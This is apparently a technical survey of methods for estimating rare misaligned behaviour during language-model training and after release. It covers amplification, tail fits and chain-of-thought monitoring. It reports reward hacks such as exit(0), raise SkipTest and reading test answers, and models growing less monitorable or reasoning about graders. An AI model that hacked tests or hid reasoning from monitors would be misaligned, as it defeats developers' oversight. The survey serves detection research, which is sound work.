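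Logit-path extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in the same test. But the developers sampled directly from the model with refusals removed, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues had used to keep the importance weights stable.

The straight line has been observed but isn't guaranteed, and it can break if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the target model deletes a test once in 100,000 rollouts and recognizes the test's inputs once in a million, while the less safe model often recognizes inputs but almost never deletes tests. Mixing in the less safe model then increases only how often inputs are recognized. The line gives an estimate of about one in a million, 11 times lower than the true combined rate of both failures.

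### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), a method from Reichherzer and colleagues, needs a judge at only one setting. It uses two checkpoints of the same model, one from before and one from after training that made a failure rarer. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens using a function that always takes the same time. The failure is using a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information.

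#### Amplify

For each possible next token u after the text h, the program calculates how much training changed its log-probability:

d(u | h) = log p_before(u | h) − log p_after(u | h)

It then adds α times this difference to the earlier checkpoint's log-probabilities and rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives the earlier checkpoint, and −1 gives the later one. Positive values move past the earlier checkpoint in the opposite direction to training, which should make the suppressed failure more common.

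#### Locate

As failures approach 100% of rollouts, their rate can't keep growing at the same pace, so the line bends. The best place to measure is just before the bend, where failures are common but the line is still straight. Searching for that place with a judge would require it to label many rollouts.

ALE searches for a value of α using a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which it computes from token probabilities alone. For each rollout from the amplified model, it divides the text's probability under that model by its probability under the earlier checkpoint and takes the logarithm, then averages the results across rollouts. If amplification only moved probability from clean responses to failing ones, this average would depend only on how much the failure rate had risen. Reichherzer and colleagues use that simplification to draw a rough curve of failure rates,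 usually from 128 unjudged rollouts at each value of α. They then pick the highest α at which the logarithm of the estimated failure rate still rises linearly. The curve is too rough for the final estimate because amplification also changes which failing and clean responses the model writes.

#### Estimate

The team judges about 1,000 new rollouts at the chosen setting. Their failure rate gives one point on the line, and the failing rollouts also reveal its slope. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts, so its slope is the sum of their slopes. Dividing by P(α) gives the failure-conditioned score identity:

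d log P(α)/dα = average of d log p_α(y)/dα over failing rollouts y

The proportional growth rate of the failure rate is the average proportional growth rate of the failing texts, weighted by how often the amplified model writes each one. Suppose there are only two failing texts, one with a probability of 8% and a proportional growth rate of 1 per unit of α, the other with a probability of 2% and a rate of 2. Their total probability of 10% then grows at a proportional rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A text's growth rate is a sum over its tokens, where each token contributes its d minus the average d of all the tokens the amplified model could have chosen at that point.

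If s is the slope at the chosen setting α*, the estimated rate at any other setting β is

P(β) = P(α*) × exp[(β − α*) × s]

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 rollouts (about 12%) failed at α* = 4.5. With a slope of, say, 1.5, the estimated rate would be 0.014% for the earlier checkpoint and 0.003% for the later one. If the true slope were 10% steeper, the later checkpoint's rate would be 0.0014%, less than half the estimate. Errors in the slope matter more the further the line is extrapolated.

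#### Accuracy and failures

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 on short expressions and 12 on complete functions from a security benchmark. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates as low as about 10⁻⁵ (0.001%). The median error was a factor of about 1.4 in both groups.

ALE mainly reduces the number of rollouts that need judging. On the short expressions, it used 14,300 judged rollouts, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling with a judged pilot like Angell and colleagues' search. Including unjudged rollouts, the totals were similar, at 50,200 for ALE and 56,100 for importance sampling, and importance sampling had the smaller median error, at 1.19-fold. With the same number of labels, ALE had a median error of 1.35-fold, compared with 2.11-fold for a line fitted to four settings, as in logit-path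 extrapolation.

The 37 out of 41 figure excludes rates with fewer than five failures in the direct count and cases where ALE gave no estimate. In a separate run on the short expressions, with a stricter rule for choosing the setting, ALE's estimates were within a factor of three in 30 of 35 cases, and it gave no estimate in the other five.

ALE can be badly wrong if the team measures too close to the bend. In one function task, 698 of 1,024 amplified rollouts failed, and the line would have overestimated the two checkpoints' rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the rollouts fail, but the researchers added that rule after seeing the direct counts for this task.

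On another task, ALE and reweighting both underestimated the failure rate because training had changed the kind of failure. The model had to write a function that reads a data file without running any code hidden in it, and training taught it to call a safe loading function. At training step 9, the direct count found 8 failures in 100,000 rollouts. ALE's estimate was about an eighth of that rate, and reweighting the same amplified rollouts gave about a twenty-fifth. All eight failures called the safe function but did not handle an error it raised. The amplified model rarely made this less dangerous mistake, and training had suppressed the original failure so well that it did not appear in the count.

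ALE cross-checks its estimate with importance sampling on the same batch. Both estimates were much too low in this task, so even close agreement between them would not prove them right. All the tests used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so ALE's accuracy on long agent sessions is unknown.

### Estimating without a second model

Physicists have long studied rare events with Markov chains, random sequences in which each step depends only on the one before. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to text. The method starts with a complete response, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favors responses with more of the property under study. Reweighting the results corrects for that preference and recovers the frequencies in the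 original model.

The experiments used an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The targets were passages that were unusually complex, unusually probable or unusually improbable. Each analysis took about 400 million tokens. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens could not reach probabilities nearly as low.

Such a chain needs a score that increases gradually as a response gets closer to the behavior. A judge that only answers yes or no gives the chain no direction to move in. A team could train a model to provide the score, but would run into the original problem of having too few examples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a behavior with rate μ provides only one example per 1/μ ordinary rollouts.

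*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's own activations to guide sampling early on. The program writes many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by their activations. It copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Later, it groups responses by a harmfulness score. Every token comes from the target model, and the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups.

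The gains at very low rates were modest. On a story prompt with a toxic-response rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. With 14,336 samples per run, its estimates averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, but their standard deviation was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, so a single run gave an unreliable estimate. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ in the same test, so it was less precise than direct sampling on this prompt.

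Weighted ensemble sampling also suits a team that may revise its definition of the behavior. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold on another story prompt and rescored the existing samples. At the lowest threshold, the weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were off by 58% because the altered model's samples were concentrated among responses that met the original definition.

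### When the behavior is rising

No known study directly tests these methods on a behavior that grows between checkpoints, so their value for that purpose can only be inferred. ALE's function tasks come closest. They use earlier and later checkpoints of one training run, but the failure becomes rarer. In the file-reading task, it fell from 25 in 5,824 rollouts at step 6 to 5 in 50,000 at step 8.

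The formulas work equally well in the other direction, since they don't depend on which checkpoint came first. Reichherzer and colleagues also trained three versions of a model towards insecure code and showed that amplification raised their failure rates along similar curves. They did not report how accurately ALE would have estimated those versions' rates.

This method would be easiest to apply in retrospect, once a behavior has become common. The team can then use the late checkpoint as the altered model and estimate the behavior's rate at earlier checkpoints. This could show when the rate began to grow and whether its log-odds rose steadily, but it would be too late to give advance warning in that run.

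To get an early warning, the team would have to amplify the change between two checkpoints that both show the behavior rarely. That change includes everything the model learned in between, most of which may have nothing to do with the behavior. Amplifying it could make the model's output incoherent before the behavior becomes common enough to measure. The problem is likely to be worse for neighboring checkpoints, because small differences need more amplification. It is less of a problem for a safety fine-tune, where much of the change concerns the failure itself.

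ALE's estimates would also be one-sided. The method produces an estimate only if amplification makes the failure more common, so when the team amplifies the direction of training, every estimate it gets will show a rise. If the behavior is stable or falling, ALE should produce no estimate, so a team that treats missing estimates as gaps in the data would see only increases.

Amplifying the change between checkpoints does not forecast later training either. Under the earlier model of plain policy-gradient growth, the cheating rate rises from 0.01% to 0.02% in the first 500 steps. Applying the same change in log-odds again gives 0.04% at step 1,000, but the actual rate is 50%. The forecast would be correct only if growth were logistic.

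Using one fixed altered model for the whole run looks more promising. The team could steer an early checkpoint towards the behavior, or train a copy to show it, and judge a single batch of its rollouts. For each checkpoint, the team then computes the probabilities of those same texts, which gives new importance weights without more judging. With 20 checkpoints and 1,000 rollouts per batch, the team would judge 1,000 rollouts instead of 20,000. Sampling errors should also partly cancel when comparing checkpoints, because every estimate uses the same texts.

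This method can underestimate the rate if the model being trained finds new ways to misbehave that the altered model never writes. Four types of cheat in EleutherAI's series appeared only after the overall rate had reached about 1%. A fixed batch from before that point would probably have missed them, so the estimated rate would have risen too slowly. Direct samples from the current checkpoint can reveal new types once they are common enough to appear, and the team can then build a new altered model and rescore the earlier checkpoints.

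ALE's published errors give a rough idea of how large a rise must be for the method to detect it. On short expressions, its estimates scattered around the direct counts by a factor of 1.78, which is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If errors of that size were independent at two checkpoints, the rate would have to rise about tenfold for an 80% chance of detection. On complete functions, where the scatter was 2.36-fold, the required rise would be about thirtyfold. Some of this scatter comes from error in the direct counts, so the method may do somewhat better.

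ALE used about 3,600 rollouts per short-expression case, of which about 1,000 needed a judge. Detecting a tenfold rise by direct counting takes about 10,600 rollouts per checkpoint from a starting rate of 0.01%, and about 106,000 from 0.001%. The indirect method therefore saves many rollouts only at the lowest rates, and it is poorly suited to detecting a doubling. It may be most useful for deciding which checkpoints deserve a large direct count.

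The table compares the methods as their developers tested them. The number of labels is per prompt unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Access needed | Labels needed | Lowest rate checked | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with steering | Weights and activations | 500 to 1,000, plus a shared pilot | About 10⁻⁴ by its developers; 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ in a later test, with very noisy results | Misses failures that the altered model rarely writes |
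| Logit-path extrapolation | Token scores from the target model and a less safe version | 10 per setting to find the starting point, then 13 to 100 per setting | About 10⁻⁵, for sorting prompts only | The line misleads if the two models fail in different ways |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Token probabilities from two checkpoints | About 1,000, plus about 2,600 unjudged rollouts | About 10⁻⁵ | Overestimates near the bend; can miss a new kind of failure |
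| Markov chains | Token probabilities and a gradual score | Millions of automatic scores | Below the reach of 4 million direct samples, so unchecked by counting | Slow, and unsuited to yes-or-no judgments |
| Weighted ensemble | Activations and a gradual score | About 1,000 to 14,000 automatic scores | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | Single runs vary by more than the rate itself |

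## Forecasting the worst cases across many prompts

Suppose a team runs 1,000 prompts on a checkpoint and sees no misaligned behavior. After release, users send the model a million similar prompts, and a few of those may trigger the behavior far more often than any prompt in the test. Importance sampling can't reveal this because it only estimates rates on prompts the team already has. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast the highest rates among the later prompts from the highest rates in the test set.

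### Extending the tail

The method takes the rate p on each test prompt and converts it to an elicitation score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A rate of 0.0001% scores −2.63, 1% scores −1.53, and 50% scores 0.37. The score rises without limit as the rate approaches 100%, so a line drawn through the scores can never forecast a rate above 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the method assumes that

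ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three standard distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes a straight line when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel tail but no proof, so the case for the method rests mainly on how well its forecasts turn out.

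They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back to a rate gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts. On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose the ten highest rates among 1,000 prompts lie exactly on a line, with the highest at 0.01% and the tenth highest at 0.0001%. The tenth-highest rate marks the top 1% of prompts and the highest marks the top 0.1%. If p is the rate, −ln p falls from 13.8 at the tenth highest to 9.2 at the highest, a factor of 2/3. Applying the same factor three more times extends the forecast to a million prompts.

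| Number of prompts | Rate on the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The same line reaches a rate of 1% at about one prompt in 51,000, so about 20 of the million prompts should trigger the behavior more than 1% of the time. The line also predicts that one rollout on each of the million prompts would produce 1.3 cases on average from the top 1% of prompts alone, which makes the aggregate risk about 73%. One rollout on each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have produced no cases.

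### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 prompts per substance written by a language model. In most of the tests, the behavior was writing one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, because its rate can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts, which assumes that −ln p follows a log-normal distribution.

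| Forecast | Test prompts | Later prompts | Typical error, tail fit | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate on the worst prompt | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | Share in the full set | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 20-fold | 330-fold |

The log-normal method does badly because ordinary prompts determine most of its curve. It underestimated the worst prompt's rate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit. A 50-fold error is still large. The tail fit came within a factor of ten of the worst prompt's true rate in 72% of cases. None of these tests reached a million prompts, so the example above extrapolates beyond them.

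The errors were much smaller in a more realistic test, where Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each prompt at least 100 times and the researchers checked whether its answers contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 later prompts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst test prompt gave a threefold error. The test excluded substances for which a preliminary sample already contained a prompt with a rate of 50% or more.

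In another experiment, more closely related to misalignment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set the model's role). The tail fit's forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no test prompt had made the model favor the misaligned option, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively. The tail fit's advantage was smaller in these cases, which are the ones where a developer would most need a forecast.

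Angell and colleagues used their rate estimates for a random 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict how likely the worst of several unseen requests was to exceed a given rate. The predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%. The test was made easier because rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. The method drew on extreme value theory but used the observed distribution without fitting a tail.

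### Estimating the share of prompts directly

The tail fit needs a rate for every test prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler case in which each prompt either triggers the behavior or doesn't. They ran the model at temperature zero and tried to estimate how often a random prompt would make it choose one particular token as its next output.

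They used models with one, two and four layers and eight formally specified kinds of input, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words. Each token in a prompt was drawn independently, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of any prompt. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind to find how likely each output token was, then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

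Wu and Hilton compared two families of methods. One family, importance sampling, searches for prompts that trigger the token and reweights them by how likely they were to occur. One version of it adjusts the odds of each input token separately. A second version changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that matter in combination.

Activation extrapolation doesn't require finding a triggering prompt. Its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on n ordinary prompts and splits each into two parts, one of which points towards the target token. It then pairs every first part with every second part to get n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target. The method assumes the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

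Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD. However, many raw estimates were zero, which made the error measure infinite. Before comparing the methods, the researchers therefore adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Wu and Hilton also point out that importance sampling fails when triggering prompts are too hard to find, which is why they remain interested in activation extrapolation.

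### Scoring estimates that can be zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed an error measure that doesn't need this adjustment. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α determines how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate produces about the same loss as a tenfold overestimate. At α = 2, the underestimate produces nearly five times as much loss. The researchers multiply each loss by p^(α−2) so that a tenfold error counts about equally at a probability of one in a billion and at one in 100,000.

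Without this weighting, the loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate. Squared error on a logarithmic scale is not a proper scoring rule, and it is undefined at zero.

Parulekar and Liu also developed a new estimation method based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

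1. The program starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary prompts and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
2. It keeps the best-scoring 40% and copies them at random until there are 2,000 again.
3. It moves each copy in small random steps, guided by a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and rejects any move that falls below the current cutoff.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with a higher cutoff each time, until the cutoff is the point at which the target becomes the top choice.

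The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. If 40% survive each round, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

On Wu and Hilton's test problems, the best method depended on the loss. With α = 1.5, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without the fitted adjustment and fixed an error in the QLD code. They treat QLD as the strongest of the earlier methods, which reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking.

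The new method's estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token. On hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, its loss at α = 1.5 was about four times QLD's, probably because the fitted distribution didn't match the real activations well enough. Both studies used tiny models and single-token outputs, so neither shows that these methods would work for behavior such as reward hacking in a long coding session. A team choosing an estimator for monitoring can still borrow the idea of first deciding how much worse a missed rise would be than a false alarm.

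### When one prompt drives the forecast

A fit to ten values can depend heavily on one of them. In the worked example, suppose the worst prompt's rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1% at the next checkpoint while the rates on the other 999 stay the same. Refitting the line raises the forecast for the worst of a million prompts from 6.5% to about 37%.

Such a change could be an early sign of real growth. If each prompt had its own weights, plain policy-gradient growth would raise the highest rate tenfold before the second highest had risen by half. Fine-tuning on examples of the behavior would be more likely to raise all the rates together. Training can therefore change the shape of the tail as well as its height, and the forecast may move well before the average rate does.

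The change could also be specific to one prompt. To check, the team can refit the line without that prompt, which in this example would return the forecast to 6.5%. It can also write variants of the prompt and measure their rates. If several of those rates have risen too, the growth is probably not limited to one wording.

Noise in the measured rates can create a tail where none exists. Suppose every one of 1,000 prompts has a true rate of 1% and the team runs each 100 times. About 18 prompts will show four or more cases by chance, and about three will show five or more. The team would fit its line to these prompts and forecast even worse ones, although all the prompts are equally risky. It can avoid much of this error by picking the highest prompts with one set of rollouts and measuring their rates with another.

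### Comparing two checkpoints

Jones and colleagues used tail fits to predict which of two models would write the single most effective attack prompt for a fixed budget. This was their closest test to a comparison of checkpoints, which they did not make. The predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the two outcomes differed more than 100-fold, the predictions were right 79% of the time. This suggests that tail fits can detect very large differences between checkpoints but not small ones. Jones and colleagues attached no uncertainty to their forecasts.

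A rough interval for a single forecast is easy to calculate. Let k be the average distance between the nine highest scores and the tenth highest. If the tail is straight and the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the true slope runs from 0.57k to 2.19k, and the forecast for n prompts drawn like the 1,000 test prompts is

ψ(n) = ψ₁₀ + slope × ln(n/100)

where ψ₁₀ is the tenth-highest score. With k = 0.176, the slope in the worked example, the forecast for the worst of a million prompts runs from 0.4% to 67%. Testing 10,000 prompts and using the top 100 scores would narrow this to between about 3% and 15%. Both intervals leave out errors in the measured rates and any bend in the tail.

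If the rate on every prompt doubled, the forecast would rise only from 6.5% to about 10%, which is well inside either interval. With ten scores from separate sets of prompts at each checkpoint, the slope would have to change about fourfold to give an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 100 scores, a change of about 1.5-fold would be enough.

To compare two checkpoints, a team should run the same prompts the same number of times on both and fit the same number of top scores. It can then resample the prompts many times, keeping each prompt's two rates together, and refit both lines each time to get an interval for the difference between the forecasts. This interval will be somewhat unreliable, because about 37% of the resamples will leave out the worst prompt and none can include a prompt worse than those already tested. The team should also compare the cutoff rates for the top 1% of prompts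 at each checkpoint, since these need no extrapolation.

Even a large change in the forecast applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose one later prompt in 10,000 asks the model to repair a broken tool, and the model misbehaves on half of these. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such request, so the fitted tail would probably not reflect them. A million prompts would include about 100. Users can also change what they ask once they learn what the model can do, and some will search for prompts that make it misbehave. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such shifts. They suggest continuing to measure the highest rates after release and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive.

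## Reading reasoning traces while training runs

The methods described so far can measure a behavior only if the model, or an altered version of it, shows that behavior at least occasionally on some prompt. Reasoning traces are another source of evidence, because a model may mention a behavior in them many times before first carrying it out.

Suppose a model can't fix a bug and thinks about deleting the failing test. In one rollout, it decides against this and submits a program that fails. In another, it deletes the test, but the scoring program restores the original file and the submission fails anyway. Both rollouts appear in the training record as failed tasks with no reward. Someone who read the traces would see that the model considered cheating in both rollouts and tried it in the second.

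### Considering, attempting and succeeding

A team can keep three separate counts for the same behavior:

- **Considering:** in its trace, the model raises the behavior as something it could do.
- **Attempting:** the model takes an action that would produce the behavior if it worked.
- **Succeeding:** the action works, for example because the tests now pass.

If the model raises the idea of editing the tests and then rejects it, the trace should count as considering it, and the rejection should be recorded too. A trace should not count if the model only repeats an instruction not to edit the tests.

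The table shows an invented series for a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks, with 5,000 rollouts at each checkpoint.

| Training step | Considering | Attempting | Succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 400 | 150 | 15 | 4 |
| 600 | 500 | 150 | 75 |
| 800 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 3,300 | 3,000 |

At step 200, only the number of rollouts in which the model considers cheating has clearly risen. If the rate had not changed and the rollouts were independent, a split as uneven as 20 to 50 would occur about once in 2,000 comparisons. Attempts have clearly risen by step 400 and successes by step 600, so counting how often the model considers cheating gives about 400 more steps of warning than counting successes. Successful cheating becomes dominant between steps 800 and 1,000.

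A model might consider cheating more and more often but reject it every time, so the team should also plot how often rollouts in which the model considers cheating lead to an attempt. In the table, this share rises from 4% at step 200 to 10% at step 400 and 94% at step 1,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes counts of this kind for two finished models. In a difficult cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and about contacting them in 43% of a sample of rollouts. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, considered this in fewer than 4% of rollouts and arguably attempted contact in 0.2%, or about one attempt for every 20 rollouts in which it considered it.

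Counting how often a model considers cheating does not by itself lower the upper limit on how often it attempts to cheat. If the model considers cheating in 20 of 5,000 rollouts and never attempts it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/20 on the attempt rate among those 20. This works out to about 3/5,000 across all rollouts, the same limit as without the traces.

For a better estimate, the team can cut each of the 20 traces just after the first mention of cheating, restore the files and tools to their state at that point, and have the same checkpoint continue 100 times. If the model attempts to cheat in 40 of the 2,000 continuations, the estimated rate is 2% of the 0.4% of rollouts that mention cheating, or 0.008% of all rollouts. At that rate, the team would have to run 12,500 full rollouts to expect a single attempt. But the estimate rests on only 20 starting points, so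 it may be imprecise, and it leaves out any attempt that the model doesn't mention beforehand.

The distinction between attempts and successes also matters when a team tests its judge. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that their monitors in two sabotage tests often flagged rollouts in which the model had attempted the sabotage and failed. These flags counted as false positives under the tests' labels, although the attempts were real. The researchers removed some of the ambiguous cases as a short-term fix.

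### OpenAI's monitoring of a model in training

The founding example of this approach is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025), which describes how OpenAI monitored its most advanced reasoning model of the time during RL. The model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. OpenAI prompted an older model, GPT-4o, to read the rollouts as training went on and look for signs that the reasoning model was cheating or skipping tests instead of writing working code.

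The model learned two hacks that spread to nearly every training environment. The first, `exit(0)`, used a bug to end the program before all the tests had run. The second, `raise SkipTest`, triggered an error that made the testing software skip tests. Both hacks left recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could find cases with a text search and check how many the monitor had caught. They compared two versions of the monitor, both based on GPT-4o.

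| | Actions and outputs only | Traces, actions and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| `exit(0)` cases caught | 40% | 93% |
| `raise SkipTest` cases caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both hacks combined | 60% | 95% |
| Share of flags that were one of these two hacks | 81% | 77% |

The monitor that could read traces missed 5% of cases, compared with 40% for the other. The last row understates the accuracy of both monitors because correct flags for other kinds of cheating count as errors there.

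Staff fixed the bugs behind each hack when they noticed it, and the hacking rate dropped quickly. They noticed `exit(0)` at the same time as the monitor. The monitor found `raise SkipTest` first, but the researchers doubt that people would have been far behind, because the hack was simple and very common. The case therefore shows that a monitor can recognize hacks reliably, but it is weaker evidence that reading traces gives early warning. The percentages cover all of training, and most cases presumably came from periods when the hacks were widespread, so the monitor may have caught a different share of the first few.

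The monitor had a clearer advantage with hacks that worked on only some tasks, which people are less likely to see in a small sample. In some cases, the model recovered the reference solution from compiled files that staff had forgotten to remove. In others, it read the expected answers from the test files, or wrote its own version of a whole software library to replace the functions that checked its work. These hacks produced smaller spikes in flags. The researchers knew of few hacks that the monitor had missed, but they had not searched for them systematically.

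A second experiment in the same study shows how a trace monitor's flags can rise faster than the cheating itself. The researchers trained a less advanced model in an environment where it could edit the tests, and had GPT-4o read only its traces. The cheating rate rose steadily. The share of cheats that GPT-4o caught also rose, to nearly 100%, because the model stated its plans more openly. If a monitor goes from catching half of all cheats to catching all of them while the true rate doubles, the number of flags quadruples.

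### Measuring how much traces reveal

A team that counts bad reasoning at successive checkpoints therefore needs to know whether the traces remain equally informative. Guan and colleagues call this property monitorability and define it as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of a model's behavior. They score it as

share of real cases flagged × share of clean cases not flagged

A monitor that guesses at random gets a monitorability score of 0.25. The score does not depend on how common the behavior is, so it is suitable for comparing checkpoints. The F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, changes as the behavior becomes more or less common. If a monitor correctly classifies 99% of rollouts with the behavior and 99% of those without it, its F1 is 0.99 when half of the rollouts contain the behavior, but only about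 0.17 when one in 1,000 does. Its monitorability score is 0.98 in both cases. However, the monitorability score does not show how many flags are false alarms, which can far outnumber the real cases when a behavior is rare.

To calculate the score, the researchers need to know what the model really did. They used three kinds of test:

- In an *intervention* test, they change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and measure how much the model's answers shift. The monitor has to recognize the hint's influence.
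- In a *process* test, the model solves a problem that has only a few known routes to the answer, and the monitor has to identify the route.
- In an *outcome-property* test, the result reveals the behavior. If a model passes the tests on an impossible programming task, for instance, it must have cheated.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitors that read only the traces did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer traces were generally more informative. Traces were least useful when the misbehavior needed no planning, as when a model falsely claimed to have finished a task after its tools had failed.

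Guan and colleagues also tracked monitorability during parts of two large RL runs, one for o3 and one for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, the average score rose considerably in the first steps and then stayed mostly level, although it fell noticeably in the middle of the Codex Max run. The score largely rose and fell with the length of the traces. They concluded that RL at that scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but cautioned that they had studied only two runs.

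The early rise in monitorability can inflate a count of bad reasoning, as GPT-4o's improving detection did in Baker and colleagues' second experiment. The team can reduce this risk by running the same monitorability tests with the same monitor at every checkpoint.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The reassuring results from 2025 did not hold for OpenAI's next generation of models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its traces.

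Most of the decline comes from shorter traces. At the same reasoning setting, Astra writes much less than Sol and more often leaves its trace empty or nearly empty. In three of the test environments, the difference largely disappears when OpenAI compares longer traces of equal length. The difference remains in two others. In one of them, a patient's opinion influences Astra's medical answers, but the trace gives a justification that appears independent of that opinion. A monitor that sees only actions does better with Astra than with Sol, but one that sees everything generally does worse.

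Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. A model that can plan a behavior without writing a trace can carry it out with nothing for a trace monitor to find.

OpenAI also tested how well models can control their traces by instructing them, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability grew markedly during RL in Astra, unlike in earlier models. Traces from a late checkpoint may therefore be less trustworthy than those from an early one.

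The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning traces is unknown. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design called recurrent depth, in which part of the model's reasoning is not in natural language. Several OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, criticized the original report of this design for causing undue alarm. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the greater control, and fairly confident that no significant direct grading of traces took place.

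OpenAI adds that its concerns about Astra evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It has found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. If that is right, traces should remain useful for detecting behaviors that take a lot of planning.

### Reasoning about graders

Reasoning about graders can become more common in the traces well before behavior changes. The rise in o3's awareness of alignment tests was part of a broader increase in this kind of reasoning. Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) use the term metagaming for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored when that information comes from outside the task's story. An example is reasoning about whether hidden tests will run after the code is submitted. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model would have to do it in order to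 behave well only when someone is checking.

During part of o3's RL training, metagaming increased in both capability tests and alignment tests. Longer traces do not explain the increase, since metagaming rose steadily in the log-falsification test mentioned earlier while the traces stayed about the same length.

The growth depended on the incentives in the prompt. In one test, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased during training when it was told that a high score would prevent its deployment. The researchers saw no such increase when they changed the prompt so that a low score would prevent deployment. A team that tested only the second version would have missed the trend.

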